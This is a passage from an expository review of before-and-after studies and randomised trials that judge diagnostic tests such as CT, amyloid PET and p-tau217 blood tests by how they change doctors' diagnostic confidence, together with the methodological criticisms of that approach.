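This error in calibration has surprisingly little effect on the index. Suppose the film settles the question and the doctor always ends at 99% or 1%. A doctor who starts at 50% then scores 4.60 whatever the film shows. One who starts at the correct 36% scores 5.17 for a fracture and 4.02 for no fracture, for an expected score of 4.43. The number the doctor uses to express certainty matters far more. If the doctor who started at 50% ended at 99.9% or 0.1% instead, the score would rise from 4.60 to 6.91, although the patient, the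 film and the treatment would be the same.

### Head scans and body scans

The method spread beyond the ACR because of computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays and a computer to image cross-sections of the body. The first American scanner went into use in 1973. According to Boyle, hospitals had installed or bought 100 scanners by June 1975, when only 13 clinical papers on CT had appeared in English, and more than 1,000 scanners were in place within five years of the first. The early machines cost about $350,000 each, and health planners wanted to know quickly whether they were worth it. Asking doctors what they had learned from a scan was much faster than studying patients' health, which would take years.

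Fineberg and colleagues published a study of head CT in JAMA in 1977. This article prompted the letter about the Michigan pilot, and it used both of the Michigan ideas. Fineberg's team added a question about management, asking doctors who requested a scan which other tests they would definitely or probably require if no CT scanner were available. Comparing that list with what the doctors did after the scan gives an estimate of the tests CT had replaced.

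Fineberg also worked on a study of body CT. *Clinical efficacy of computed body tomography* (Wittenberg, Fineberg and colleagues, 1978) gathered data from the referring doctors of 184 patients. CT improved the doctor's understanding of the diagnosis in 41% of patients. It contributed to a change of treatment in 17% and made planned treatment more precise in another 10%. In 43%, it reassured the doctor about treatment already planned. The benefit to the patient is hardest to see in this last group.

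### The objections of 1982

By the early 1980s the method had drawn criticism from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science and technology from 1972 to 1995. Wagner and Krieger, of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, wrote their paper on X-rays as a background volume to OTA's *The Implications of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Medical Technology* (1982). They liked that measuring changes of belief connects a test, if loosely, with treatment, and that it takes account of the value of negative results, which a simple count of abnormal findings leaves out. But they doubted that the results of such studies could guide medical decisions.

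#### Why ask doctors if the accuracy is known?

A likelihood ratio calculated from sensitivity and specificity already measures how much information a test provides. Wagner and Krieger questioned replacing it with a ratio based on doctors' guesses, which can only add error.

Figures that Wagner and Krieger report for the urogram suggest that the two ratios measure different things, and that this objection is therefore not decisive. In a large cooperative study, the urogram was positive in 78.2% of patients with serious disease of the blood vessels of one kidney and in 11.4% of patients with essential hypertension. A normal urogram therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.218/0.886, or about 0.25, and should divide the odds of kidney disease by 4. That is a score of 1.4 on the index, whatever probability the doctor starts from. Yet many of the Michigan doctors whose patients had essential hypertension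 recorded no change.

Part of the gap may come from the patients, because mild disease is easier to miss than serious disease, which makes a normal urogram weaker evidence. Rounding may also explain some of it. A doctor who is 95% sure of essential hypertension should be almost 99% sure after a normal urogram, but might well write 95% again. The doctors may also have ignored the result. Neither the test's accuracy nor the index alone can distinguish between these explanations, but only a study that asks doctors what they believe can reveal the gap.

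Doctors can also revise their beliefs more than the evidence warrants. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, doctors' estimates implied a median likelihood ratio of 21 for a positive exercise stress test, although the evidence supported only 2.0 to 2.7. An index based on those estimates would score the test at 3.0, when the evidence supports a score of 1.0 at most.

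Another reply, from Boyle, is that a particular result's correctness can't influence what the doctor thinks on the day, because usually nobody knows whether it was correct until much later. The doctor has to rely on the test's general reputation for accuracy. Boyle adds that researchers seldom have the figures needed to calculate the objective ratio.

Wagner and Krieger are therefore right about anyone who reads the index as a property of the test alone. The index also depends on the doctor, and a doctor who overreacts to results makes a test look better. Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy avoids this confusion by treating accuracy and changes in the doctor's thinking as separate levels.

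#### Doctors who justify their own requests

Every doctor in these studies had chosen to order the X-ray. Wagner and Krieger expected such doctors to overstate what they had learned from it, and thought that only contrived clinical situations could prevent this. They also criticised the ACR for reminding doctors of their first estimates, because they believed the reminders had probably strengthened a bias towards large changes.

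The evidence on this is mixed. The Michigan doctors had also ordered their patients' urograms, and they reported little or no change for more than half the patients, so any wish to justify the request can't have been very strong in those cases, though it might have inflated the changes reported for the others. As for the reminder, Boyle describes a study of radioisotope scans at a Boston hospital in which doctors' second estimates stayed close to their first despite strong evidence from the scan, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who has just seen the first figure again seems at least as likely to stay near it as to move away from it. Without the reminder, a doctor who has forgotten the first answer may give a different one by accident, and the index would count the difference as information.

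A wish to justify the test could also affect the first estimate, a possibility Wagner and Krieger do not discuss. A doctor who wants an X-ray request to look reasonable has a motive to put the probability of a fracture at 50% when it is lower. The results for the 197 limb injuries fit that pattern, but they fit ordinary overestimation of disease equally well.

Invented cases would remove the motive, because no participant would have ordered the test, but they would also leave out whatever a doctor knows about a real patient that does not fit in a written description.

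#### What the doctor would have learned anyway

A before-and-after study attributes the whole change in belief to the test. Wagner and Krieger objected that this assumes the doctor would have learned nothing without the X-ray. The doctor's opinion might have changed over the same period anyway, and more information might have emerged later as the illness developed.

In an emergency room the first possibility is a minor concern, because little else happens in the short time between the two estimates. Bell considered the design's ability to isolate the contribution of a single procedure a strength. But the short interval doesn't address the second possibility. If the film shows pneumonia today and the patient's symptoms would have made it obvious tomorrow, the X-ray has made the diagnosis possible one day earlier. Wagner and Krieger argued that researchers should compare early and late information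 by looking at how the delay affects patients and costs.

Fineberg tried to measure this directly by asking about a world without CT, but answers to such questions may be unreliable. Wortzman, Holgate and Morgan had asked doctors a similar question in 1975 and projected from the answers that CT would reduce the use of other brain tests. When Wortzman and Holgate checked in 1979, the reduction had not happened. They blamed a shortage of scanners and poor scheduling, and they may have been right, but the doctors' plans had still not matched what happened.

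Knaus and Schroeder found in hospital records that after one university hospital introduced head CT, its use of pneumoencephalograms, unpleasant examinations in which doctors inject air around the brain, fell by 80%. Its use of cerebral arteriograms, X-rays of the brain's arteries, fell by only 15.6%. Boyle notes that many hospitals were already replacing some of the older tests when the scanners arrived, so these figures do not isolate the effect of CT.

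None of the replies resolves this objection. To find out what doctors would have believed without a test, researchers need a comparison group of similar patients who did not have it. Boyle responded to the weaknesses of the earlier CT studies by randomly assigning patients to different scans.

#### Low information and waste

Wagner and Krieger pointed out that examinations that give the doctor very little information may still be worth doing, even if a study finds that they make up more than half of the total. If missing a rare disease would lead to deaths, a doctor may sensibly order a test to rule it out, even though most of the results will barely change what the doctor thinks.

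The Michigan study was open to this criticism because it covered only the most likely diagnosis. The ACR's forms partly addressed it by also covering the most significant disease. In the example of the man with a cough, the fall in the probability of cancer from 5% to 1% gets a substantial score, although a study of the leading diagnosis would have missed it. But the score would be the same if the disease were trivial, because the index doesn't account for how bad it would be to miss the disease or whether doctors can treat it.

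Those facts determine whether a test is wasteful. McNeil and colleagues, whose work Wagner and Krieger review, compared two policies for patients with high blood pressure. Under one, doctors screened everyone with a urogram and operated where surgery could help. Under the other, they gave everyone drugs. Each additional healthy patient under the screening policy cost $56,000, a figure that could not have been calculated from data on doctors' beliefs. Wagner and Krieger considered it a political question whether that cost was too high.

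The objection has a limit, though. Wagner and Krieger themselves describe new diagnostic information as a necessary condition for any effect on treatment or health. If a test almost never changed a doctor's mind about a certain kind of patient, even about the dangerous diseases, it would be hard to defend for those patients except as a way to reassure them. A low average change over all kinds of patients does not establish that a test is so uninformative, because a few large changes may be hidden among many small ones.

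Wagner and Krieger called the urogram studies "virtually meaningless" because the researchers had not separated patients with high blood pressure from the rest. That seems too harsh, since the pooled results did reveal a group of tests that had not changed doctors' minds. But they did not help doctors choose which patients to X-ray. Researchers could fix this by calculating the same index separately for each symptom or reason for testing, if they had enough patients.

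For chest X-rays, Wagner and Krieger preferred a study that recorded the symptoms, physical signs and X-ray findings of more than 1,100 emergency patients with chest complaints. Acute disease appeared on 37% of the films from patients over 40 whose physical examination was normal, compared with 4.8% of those from younger patients without physical signs. Not X-raying the younger group would have avoided 16% of all the films and missed about 1.5% of the acute findings. Most of the missed cases would have been pneumonia, which was serious enough that the researchers still recommended an X-ray for younger patients whose symptoms persisted.

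## Later before-and-after studies in hospitals and clinics

Researchers still ask doctors for their opinion before and after a test, but they now seldom ask for odds. Instead, doctors usually record a leading diagnosis and their diagnostic confidence, as a percentage or on a short scale. These forms are easier to fill in than the X-ray forms of the 1970s, but the answers are harder to interpret when the diagnosis changes.

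### CT in emergency departments

In *Changes in Physician Decision Making after CT*, Pandharipande, Alabre and colleagues studied how CT affected doctors' decisions in primary care. The same group ran a companion study in four American emergency departments between July 2012 and January 2014. It covered patients referred for CT because of abdominal pain, chest pain or breathlessness, or headache.

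Before the scan, the doctor named the leading diagnosis, rated their confidence in it from 0% to 100%, named an alternative diagnosis to rule out, and stated a plan for the patient. The doctor answered the same questions after the scan. 245 doctors completed both sets of questions for 1,280 patients.

| | Abdominal pain | Chest pain or breathlessness | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 460 | 387 | 433 |
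| Leading diagnosis changed | 51% | 42% | 24% |
| Median change in confidence, points | +25 | +20 | +13 |
| Median confidence after CT | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Decision on admission changed | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Patient returned within a month with the same complaint | 15% | 14% | 11% |

Reporting separate figures for each complaint addresses one of Wagner and Krieger's objections to the urogram studies, which had pooled patients with different problems. CT changed the leading diagnosis about twice as often for abdominal pain as for headache, and a pooled figure of 39% would have hidden this difference. The alternative diagnosis serves the same purpose as the ACR's question about the most significant disease. CT helped to confirm or exclude at least 95% of these alternatives, so a headache patient may have benefited considerably from the scan even if the leading diagnosis stayed the same.

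Half of the doctors' final ratings were 95% or higher, but the study did not establish how often the final diagnoses were right, so it cannot show whether that confidence was justified. The return visits are a poor measure of accuracy, because a patient with a correctly diagnosed kidney stone may come back in pain, and a misdiagnosed patient may recover.

An earlier study, which NEJM Clinician summarised, gave similar results for 584 adults with abdominal pain at one academic emergency department. Doctors changed their diagnosis for 49% of patients and their management plan for 42%. These patients had other tests and procedures between the two questionnaires, so CT may not have caused every change.

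### Amyloid scans for early-onset dementia

Alzheimer's disease leaves deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain. For an amyloid PET scan, a doctor injects a radioactive tracer that binds to the deposits, and a scanner shows where the tracer has collected. Zwan, Bouwman and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic impact of [18F]flutemetamol PET in early-onset dementia*, studied one such tracer in 211 patients at two Dutch memory clinics. The patients were 70 or younger. At that age, Alzheimer's more often begins with trouble in vision, speech or behaviour and is easier to mistake for something else.

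Each patient first had a standard work-up, including an MRI scan and tests of memory and thinking. At a meeting of specialists, the study neurologist then named the most probable cause and marked their confidence in it on a line from 0 to 100%. Patients entered the study only if that confidence was below 90%. The scan being studied followed an average of 71 days later. After learning whether it was positive or negative, the neurologist again named a diagnosis and marked their confidence. The neurologist received no other test results in the meantime, including those from spinal fluid tests, which the team held back.

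Average confidence rose from 69% to 88%. It rose for 183 patients (87%) and fell for the other 28 (13%), from an average of 71% to 62%. The diagnosis changed for 41 patients (19%).

| First diagnosis | Scan | Patients | Diagnosis changed | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Positive | 110 | 0 | 72% | 98% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Negative | 34 | 26 | 68% | 70% |
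| Frontotemporal dementia | Positive | 6 | 4 | 66% | 84% |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Negative | 22 | 0 | 67% | 83% |
| Other dementia | Positive | 8 | 2 | 72% | 78% |
| Other dementia | Negative | 11 | 0 | 70% | 76% |
| No degenerative disease | Positive | 9 | 9 | 58% | 96% |
| No degenerative disease | Negative | 11 | 0 | 57% | 79% |

The 110 patients in the first row account for about 70% of the total rise in confidence, although none of their diagnoses changed. The 34 patients in the second row account for less than 1% of the rise but 26 of the 41 changed diagnoses. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the scan was most useful for the patients whose doctors were already right about the amyloid.

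Confirming a diagnosis can still affect treatment. The positive scan led to a change in Alzheimer's medication for 39 of the 110 patients, and in the study as a whole such a change usually meant starting it. The doctors had already favoured Alzheimer's, but many had apparently not been sure enough to prescribe for it. After a negative scan in a patient with suspected Alzheimer's, the doctors more often ordered further tests (13 of 34 patients), as one would expect when a scan contradicts the suspected diagnosis.

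Confidence rose least for the "other" dementias. Almost half of these patients were first diagnosed with dementia with Lewy bodies. About half of people with that disease have amyloid, so neither a positive nor a negative scan is strong evidence for or against it. None of the scans changed that diagnosis.

### What a rise in confidence hides

A neurologist with the average figures from the second row might be 68% sure of Alzheimer's before the scan and 70% sure of frontotemporal dementia after it. Their confidence score would rise by only 2 points, even though they had changed their diagnosis. The probability they gave to Alzheimer's would have fallen from 68% to at most 30%, and the probability they gave to frontotemporal dementia would have risen from at most 32% to 70%.

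The emergency figures have the same problem, because the leading diagnosis changed for half the patients with abdominal pain. For those patients, subtracting the doctor's confidence before the test from the confidence after it compares confidence in two different diagnoses, as in Ng and Palmer's case of the doctor who switched from appendicitis to renal colic.

*The Sierra Leone Ultrasound Rainbow4Africa Project (SLURP)* (Lamorte, Boero and colleagues, 2016) is an extreme case. It enrolled 105 outpatients over about a month at a hospital where plain X-ray was the only other imaging. Four doctors listed 194 possible diagnoses in all and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The scans ruled out 89 of those diagnoses (46%) and added 53 new ones in 42 patients. Yet the doctors' confidence rose for 100 patients, stayed the same for 5 and fell for none.

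For 42 patients, then, the doctor's first rating applied to a list that lacked at least one diagnosis the doctor would soon consider. These omissions are a reason to think the first ratings were too high, but the rise from a common rating of 3 to a common rating of 5 does not show this.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for the probability of the first diagnosis both before and after the test. The averaging rule then applies again, so a coherent doctor's average probability for that diagnosis should not change.

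The Dutch neurologists did not give a probability for a diagnosis they had abandoned, but it could have been at most 100% minus their confidence in the new one. If the doctors in each row of the table were about equally sure whether or not they had switched, the average probability of the first diagnosis rose from 69% to somewhere between 73% and 78%. So either the first marks were too low or the final ones were too high. The entry rule could have lowered the first marks, since a doctor who wanted a scan for a patient had a reason to mark less than 90%. Selecting patients for low marks also includes some whose marks were low by chance, and those marks would tend to rise if the doctors were asked again, even without a scan.

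### Blood markers for dementia

A blood test is cheaper than PET and less invasive than drawing spinal fluid. In *Plasma biomarkers increase diagnostic confidence in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Altomare, Libri and colleagues (2024) tried out a panel of blood markers using the files of 122 patients at a clinic in Brescia, Italy. The patients had either Alzheimer's or frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a group of diseases that mainly impair behaviour, language or movement.

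Two neurologists, with 25 and 4 years of experience, read each anonymised file. They made a diagnosis from the notes of the first visit, a second after seeing the blood results, and, for 94 patients, a third after seeing the results of established tests such as spinal fluid analysis, amyloid PET or genetic tests. Each time, they rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. A third neurologist read the files they disagreed on.

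The blood markers changed the diagnosis for only 2 of the 122 patients. Among the other 120, average confidence rose from 78% to 83%. The established tests then changed 12 of 94 diagnoses, and where the diagnosis stayed the same, confidence rose from 83% to 90%.

The researchers compared these answers with the final diagnosis, which the clinic's own doctors reached about four months after the first visit. Confidence rose for 91 patients after the blood test, but for 17 of them (19%) it rose in a diagnosis that differed from the final one. After the established tests, this happened for 4 of 72 patients (6%). The comparison somewhat favours the established tests, because the doctors who made the final diagnosis had seen the results of those tests.

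A good test should make doctors less sure of a wrong diagnosis, or make them drop it. At least 17 of the 120 retained diagnoses were wrong by the clinic's standard, but doctors became less confident in the diagnosis for just one patient.

The averaging rule points to the same weakness. Since the neurologists dropped only two diagnoses, their average probability for the first diagnosis must have risen from 78% to about 82%. They may have started with too little confidence, or they may have read support for their own opinion into ambiguous numbers. With the established tests, the 12 abandoned diagnoses fell to 50% or less while the 82 retained ones rose to 90%. The average over all 94 was then between 78% and 85%, a range that includes the initial 83%. The reported rise from 83% to 90% excludes the 12 patients whose diagnoses were abandoned, for whom the established tests mattered most.

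The way the blood results were reported may have contributed. The neurologists saw raw values next to those of 27 healthy people, with no cut-off between normal and abnormal. In *Evaluating the Impact on Clinician Diagnostic Confidence and Management*, a study of a single marker at three Australian clinics, doctors instead received a report of "probably negative", "indeterminate" or "probably positive". A doctor who knows how accurate such a category is can judge much better how much to change their confidence in a diagnosis.

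### The p-tau217 test

The newest studies concern p-tau217, a form of the protein tau whose level in the blood rises in Alzheimer's disease. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a p-tau217 test called Elecsys, the fourth Alzheimer's blood test to get its clearance, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026).

Cantoni, Cotelli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of plasma p-tau217 measure improves diagnostic confidence*, again used anonymised files from Brescia, this time of 232 patients, but changed the scale. Two neurologists stated their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the patient's problems were due to Alzheimer's. A figure above 50% meant a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and a lower one meant frontotemporal lobar degeneration.

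| Final diagnosis | Patients | First visit | With p-tau217 | With established amyloid markers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 78 | 67% | 78% | 89% |
| Frontotemporal lobar degeneration | 154 | 28% | 21% | 14% |

On this scale, a change of diagnosis is a move from one side of 50% to the other. The figures also nearly satisfy the averaging rule. Over all 232 patients, the average probability of Alzheimer's was 41% before the blood test and 40% after it. Only 34% of the patients had Alzheimer's, though, so the neurologists' initial estimates were somewhat too high on average, and the blood test did little to correct them.

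The neurologists were already good at telling the two diseases apart. In a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with each disease, the chance that the neurologists had given the Alzheimer's patient the higher figure was 93% before the blood test and 97% after it. Every patient in the study had one of the two diseases, which makes the task easier than in an ordinary clinic.

Medical Xpress' *Blood test boosts Alzheimer's diagnosis accuracy to 94.5%, clinical study shows* (2026) describes a Spanish study of 200 consecutive new patients aged 50 or over with cognitive symptoms, some in general neurology and some in a specialised unit. Clinicians recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it out of 10, then read the p-tau217 result and recorded any changes. They changed the diagnosis for about one patient in four. Average confidence rose from 6.90 to 8.49, and the share of correct diagnoses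 rose from 75.5% to 94.5%.

A rating out of 10 is only roughly a probability, but if the clinicians meant about 69% and 85%, they were right more often than they expected both times, and their accuracy improved slightly more than their confidence. This is much better evidence for the test than a rise in confidence alone.

The largest study so far comes from Sweden. Palmqvist and colleagues at Lund University presented interim results in July 2026, reported in the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026). They gave questionnaires to 165 doctors before and after a blood test that combines p-tau217 with a measure of amyloid. The 1,310 patients all had mild cognitive impairment or dementia; 927 were seeing specialists and 383 were in primary care.

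| | Specialists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changed | 21.6% | 30.0% |
| Correct about Alzheimer's before the test | 74% | 65% |
| Correct about Alzheimer's after the test | 89% | 93% |
| Management changed | 49.2% | 55.9% |
| Ready to diagnose at once, after a positive result | 1.9% before, 55.4% after | No increase |
| Ready to diagnose at once, after a negative result | 0.8% before, 11.5% after | 12.9% before, 25.0% after |

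These figures put an upper limit on how often the test led doctors from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, which a study of confidence alone cannot do. In primary care, doctors changed 30 diagnoses per 100 patients and the number of correct diagnoses rose by 28, so at most about one patient in 100 can have gone from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. For specialists, the limit is about three in 100.

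Dementia specialists also assessed the primary care patients. They were right more often than the primary care doctors before the blood test (76% against 65%), but about equally often after it (94% against 93%). A positive result still did not make primary care doctors more willing to diagnose Alzheimer's on the spot. Palmqvist explains that they preferred to have a specialist confirm it. They evidently believed the result, since their working diagnoses changed, but they had a higher threshold for acting on it alone.

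The experts who decided which diagnoses were correct did not know the blood results, but they relied partly on spinal fluid tests or PET for amyloid, which the blood test also measures. If a patient had amyloid in the brain but another disease was causing the symptoms, both kinds of test could mislead in the same way, and a doctor who followed the blood test would be counted as having corrected the diagnosis. The experts also used a clinical assessment, which reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it.

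None of these studies had a comparison group, so some of the doctors might have revised their opinions even without the test results. A randomised trial can test for this. In *Impact of the Lilly SP-X p-tau217 plasma assay on management of patients*, Burnham, Hu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 538 patients to have a p-tau217 test or not, and asked the doctors in both groups for their confidence at the start and four weeks later. Researchers have also run a randomised trial of amyloid PET.

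### Criteria for a sound study

*The role of before-after studies of therapeutic impact* (Guyatt, Tugwell and colleagues, 1986) sets out what makes a before-and-after study credible. The study should address a specific clinical question, enroll consecutive patients with the relevant problem, assess the test's accuracy, and describe changes in treatment in enough detail for readers to estimate the effect on patients. The paper is about treatment plans, but the first three requirements suit studies of belief equally well. Enrolling consecutive patients, for instance, stops doctors from choosing the cases in which they expect the test to be interesting.

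While reviewing studies of brain scans for people with psychosis, Meads and Davenport found no checklist for diagnostic before-after studies. In *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* (2009), they adapted QUADAS, a list of 14 questions for judging studies of test accuracy. They dropped two questions and added four, on whether patients were recruited consecutively, why some patients had no scan, whether the researchers collected the data as events happened, and who examined the patients and read the images.

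Timing matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to remember having expected it. The doctor who starts at 30% and goes to 66% after a positive result may remember the first figure as 50% if the researchers ask for it only afterwards. The measured shift then shrinks from 36 points to 16, and the implied likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 1.9, so the test looks less informative than it was.

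The remedy is to record the first judgement before the result, but that leaves a bias in the other direction. Meads and Davenport warn that clinicians may put off a firm diagnosis when they know another test is coming. Their initial confidence is then artificially low, and the test appears to add certainty they could have had without it. A test can also look useful because doctors skipped part of the ordinary work-up. The Dutch PET study guarded well against this by requiring the full work-up and a named diagnosis first, but its entry rule made the problem of delayed diagnosis worse.

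All seven studies in the table below recorded the first judgement before the doctor saw the result. They differ in how they chose patients and checked accuracy.

| Study | Question and patients | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT in emergency departments | Three complaints, analysed separately; patients with both forms complete | Return visits only |
| Lamorte and colleagues | Any complaint; all willing adults referred for ultrasound in about a month | None |
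| Zwan and colleagues | Early-onset dementia; consecutive, but only if confidence was below 90% | None |
| Altomare and colleagues | Alzheimer's or frontotemporal disease; 23 uninformative or inconclusive files left out | Later diagnosis by the clinic's doctors |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Alzheimer's or frontotemporal disease; consecutive, but only if one of the two was probable | Later diagnosis by a dementia expert |
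| Spanish p-tau217 study | Alzheimer's; consecutive new patients with cognitive symptoms | Diagnoses scored as right or wrong |
| Swedish blood-test study | Alzheimer's; patients with mild impairment or dementia | Experts who did not know the blood result |

By these criteria, the Swedish and Spanish studies give the best evidence that doctors' opinions improved. The emergency and PET studies show that opinions changed a great deal, but not how often they changed for the better. Altomare and colleagues found that blood markers hardly ever changed a diagnosis, but they left out the inconclusive files, which removed the patients whose diagnosis a blood test was most likely to change.

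Guyatt and colleagues also worried that doctors might not do what they said they would. Zwan and colleagues dealt with this by checking the reported changes against hospital records. It is harder to check whether a change of treatment benefits the patient, so Guyatt and colleagues wanted more rigorous studies to follow any positive result.

A negative result may need less follow-up. Meads and Davenport point out that the design tends to favour the new test, so if it finds no benefit, a randomised trial is unlikely to find one. This argument is weaker when a study is affected by hindsight bias or excludes uncertain patients, since both work against the test. Their review covered 24 studies, many of them poorly reported, and they found that the checklist gave little insight into whether the weaker studies had produced more favourable results. The studies agreed that brain scans in psychosis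 revealed little affecting treatment that the patient's history and examination had not already suggested. NICE, which advises the health service in England, recommended against scanning everyone with a first episode.

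## Randomised trials with belief as the outcome

Randomised trials have a comparison group, which before-and-after studies lack. When patients are randomly assigned to have the test or not, the two groups are alike on average, so the opinions of doctors whose patients weren't tested are a good guide to what the other doctors would have come to believe over the same period without the test. If the comparison group has a different test, the trial shows which test changes doctors' opinions more.

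A trial of florbetapir, a tracer for amyloid PET, shows why the comparison matters. Michael Pontecorvo of Eli Lilly, which makes the tracer, and colleagues scanned 618 people with cognitive symptoms and gave the result to each patient's doctor either promptly or after a year. By the three-month visit, doctors who knew the result had changed the diagnosis for 32.6% of their patients, while the other doctors had changed it for 6.4% of theirs, according to Health Imaging's *Brain PET scans change management of patients with possible Alzheimer’s*. BioCentury's *Amyvid florbetapir* reports that management had changed for 68% of patients whose doctors knew the result and 56% of the other patients.

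Without a comparison group, the researchers would have reported that management changed for 68% of patients after the scan, but only 12 of those 68 percentage points can be attributed to knowing the result. Doctors' plans often change within three months whatever they learn. The error would have been much smaller for diagnosis, where the scan accounts for 26 of the 33 points. At least for this test, a before-and-after study would have measured changes of belief fairly well but greatly overstated changes of management.

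### CT, ultrasound and nuclear medicine in Montreal

In 1981, Dixon and colleagues published an early randomised trial of abdominal CT that measured time to diagnosis rather than belief. It covered 60 patients with a lump that a doctor could feel. Those who had CT first were diagnosed after 9.6 days on average, compared with 18.7 days for those who had other imaging. Boyle objected that such figures also depend on how quickly a hospital can schedule its scans.

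Boyle's own trial ran for six months from December 1978 at the Royal Victoria Hospital in Montreal. It included 231 inpatients with a suspected liver mass or pancreatic disease, and Boyle asked doctors directly what they thought. Boyle randomly assigned most of the liver patients to CT, ultrasound or nuclear medicine, in which a camera records radiation from a tracer inside the body. The pancreas patients had either CT or ultrasound. Because every patient had a scan, the trial could compare the types of scan but not the effect of having no scan.

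Before learning which scan the patient would have, the senior resident on the ward rated the suspected diagnosis as very unlikely (below 25%), unlikely (25–49%), likely (50–74%) or very likely (75% or more). Within 24 hours of the scan, the same doctor received a written report with the original form and marked any change. Wagner and Krieger had criticised the ACR for reminding doctors of their first answers. In Boyle's trial, however, every group received the reminder, so any bias it caused should largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

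Boyle counted how often the rating changed and scored the size of each change. The score was the number of levels moved, plus an extra point if the rating reached or left either end of the scale, because Boyle thought those changes were more likely to lead to a medical decision.

| Change, in either direction | Levels moved | Extra points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
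| Very unlikely to unlikely, or likely to very likely | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Very unlikely to likely, or unlikely to very likely | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Very unlikely to very likely | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the worked example of the patient at 30%, a positive result raises the probability to 66% and scores 1, while a negative result lowers it to 5% and scores 2. The negative result also scores higher on the log implied likelihood ratio (2.08 against 1.50). Boyle's weights therefore partly reproduce the effect of using odds, without asking doctors to use them.

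The score does not depend on direction, so a doctor who goes from "very likely" to "likely" gets 2 points for becoming less sure. Boyle dealt with this by separately counting moves towards either end of the scale as improvements in understanding. But that count leaves out cases where a scan rightly makes a doctor doubt a wrong diagnosis.

Boyle measured management by checking medical records for further imaging or diagnostic surgery for the same suspected condition, and for how long the investigation lasted. This assumed that a doctor who learns more from a scan will need fewer tests after it. Boyle did not compare treatments, on the grounds that too much else happens between an abdominal scan and the choice of treatment.

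For the pancreas, CT changed diagnostic thinking more than ultrasound did, but management did not differ between the two groups. For the liver, the three scans had similar effects on diagnostic thinking, but nuclear medicine had the greatest effect on management.

The liver result is puzzling if a test can affect management only by changing what the doctor thinks. The coarse scale may explain it, since a doctor who went from 76% to 99% would score zero but might well cancel the next test. Or some doctors who had asked for a nuclear scan and got CT may have ordered the nuclear scan afterwards anyway. The result could also be due to chance, since 231 patients divided among five comparison groups leaves an average of fewer than 50 in each. Because the groups were so small, the lack of a difference in management for the pancreas is also weak evidence that CT and ultrasound had equal effects.

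### Early and late amyloid PET

The European Medicines Agency had suggested further research on whether amyloid PET improves diagnostic thinking, according to *The amyloid imaging for the prevention of Alzheimer's disease consortium* (Collij, Farrar and colleagues, 2023). The consortium, AMYPAD, included the makers of the two tracers it used. Its Diagnostic and Patient Management Study (AMYPAD-DPMS) enrolled 840 patients from eight European memory clinics between 2018 and 2020. *Clinical Effect of Early vs Late Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography* (Altomare, Barkhof and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results.

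The researchers assigned patients to an early scan (within a month) or a late one (after about eight months). In a separate free-choice group, doctors could order a scan whenever they wanted. At each visit, the doctor named the cause of the patient's problems or left it undetermined, and rated their confidence in any diagnosis from 50% to 100% in 5-point steps.

The main outcome was the share of patients who had a diagnosis with "very high" confidence (at least 90%) after three months. The researchers chose 90% partly because an earlier study had found that diagnoses held with more than 90% confidence did not change after PET. Because this outcome uses only the final rating, it avoids subtracting confidence in one diagnosis from confidence in another. The late group serves as the comparison, whereas a before-and-after study has to use the first rating.

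After three months, 109 of 272 patients in the early group (40%) had a very-high-confidence diagnosis, compared with 30 of 260 (11%) in the late group, who had not yet been scanned. This share was higher in the early group at every stage of disease.

| Stage at the start | Early scan | Late scan | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory complaints without measurable impairment | 30% | 6% | 22% |
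| Mild cognitive impairment | 42% | 9% | 39% |
| Dementia | 49% | 20% | 49% |
| All patients | 40% | 11% | 37% |

The patients in the top row also had features that made early Alzheimer's more likely.

Doctors changed the diagnosis for 44% of the early group and 11% of the late group, counting a move to or from "undetermined" as a change. The early group happened to start with more undetermined patients, whose diagnoses changed most often. If it had started with the same mix as the late group, about 42% of its diagnoses would have changed, so the imbalance explains very little of the gap.

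Among patients who kept a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, average confidence rose by 14 points in the early group and by 1 point in the late group. This difference makes it more likely that the scan caused most of the 19-point average rise in the uncontrolled study by Zwan and colleagues, although its patients were younger.

The trial included the free-choice group to show how doctors use the scan when nobody restricts it. They ordered it for 87% of patients, usually because the diagnosis was unclear, and half of those scans took place within 46 days. About 69% of the group had been scanned by the three-month visit. If doctors had picked those patients at random, the results in the other two groups suggest that about 31% of the free-choice group would have had a very-high-confidence diagnosis. The actual figure was 37%. Perhaps doctors were good at judging who needed the scan soon, but the margin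 of error runs from 31% to 43%, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What random assignment leaves open

Doctors in these trials knew which scan their patient had received, or whether the patient had been scanned at all. In Montreal, CT was new and widely admired, which may have led doctors to give its reports more weight. In the AMYPAD trial, doctors in the late group knew that a scan was coming and may have put off a firm diagnosis, as Meads and Davenport warned, so the figure of 11% may be lower than it would be at a clinic with no access to PET. Collij and colleagues describe the late group as a diagnostic pathway without PET, although its doctors spent the first three months waiting for a PET scan. Testing whether expecting a scan lowered the figure would require a group of patients who were not going to be scanned.

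The trial compares early and late information, as Wagner and Krieger wanted. It shows that an early scan brings confidence sooner, but not that patients who wait for the scan end up with less confidence.

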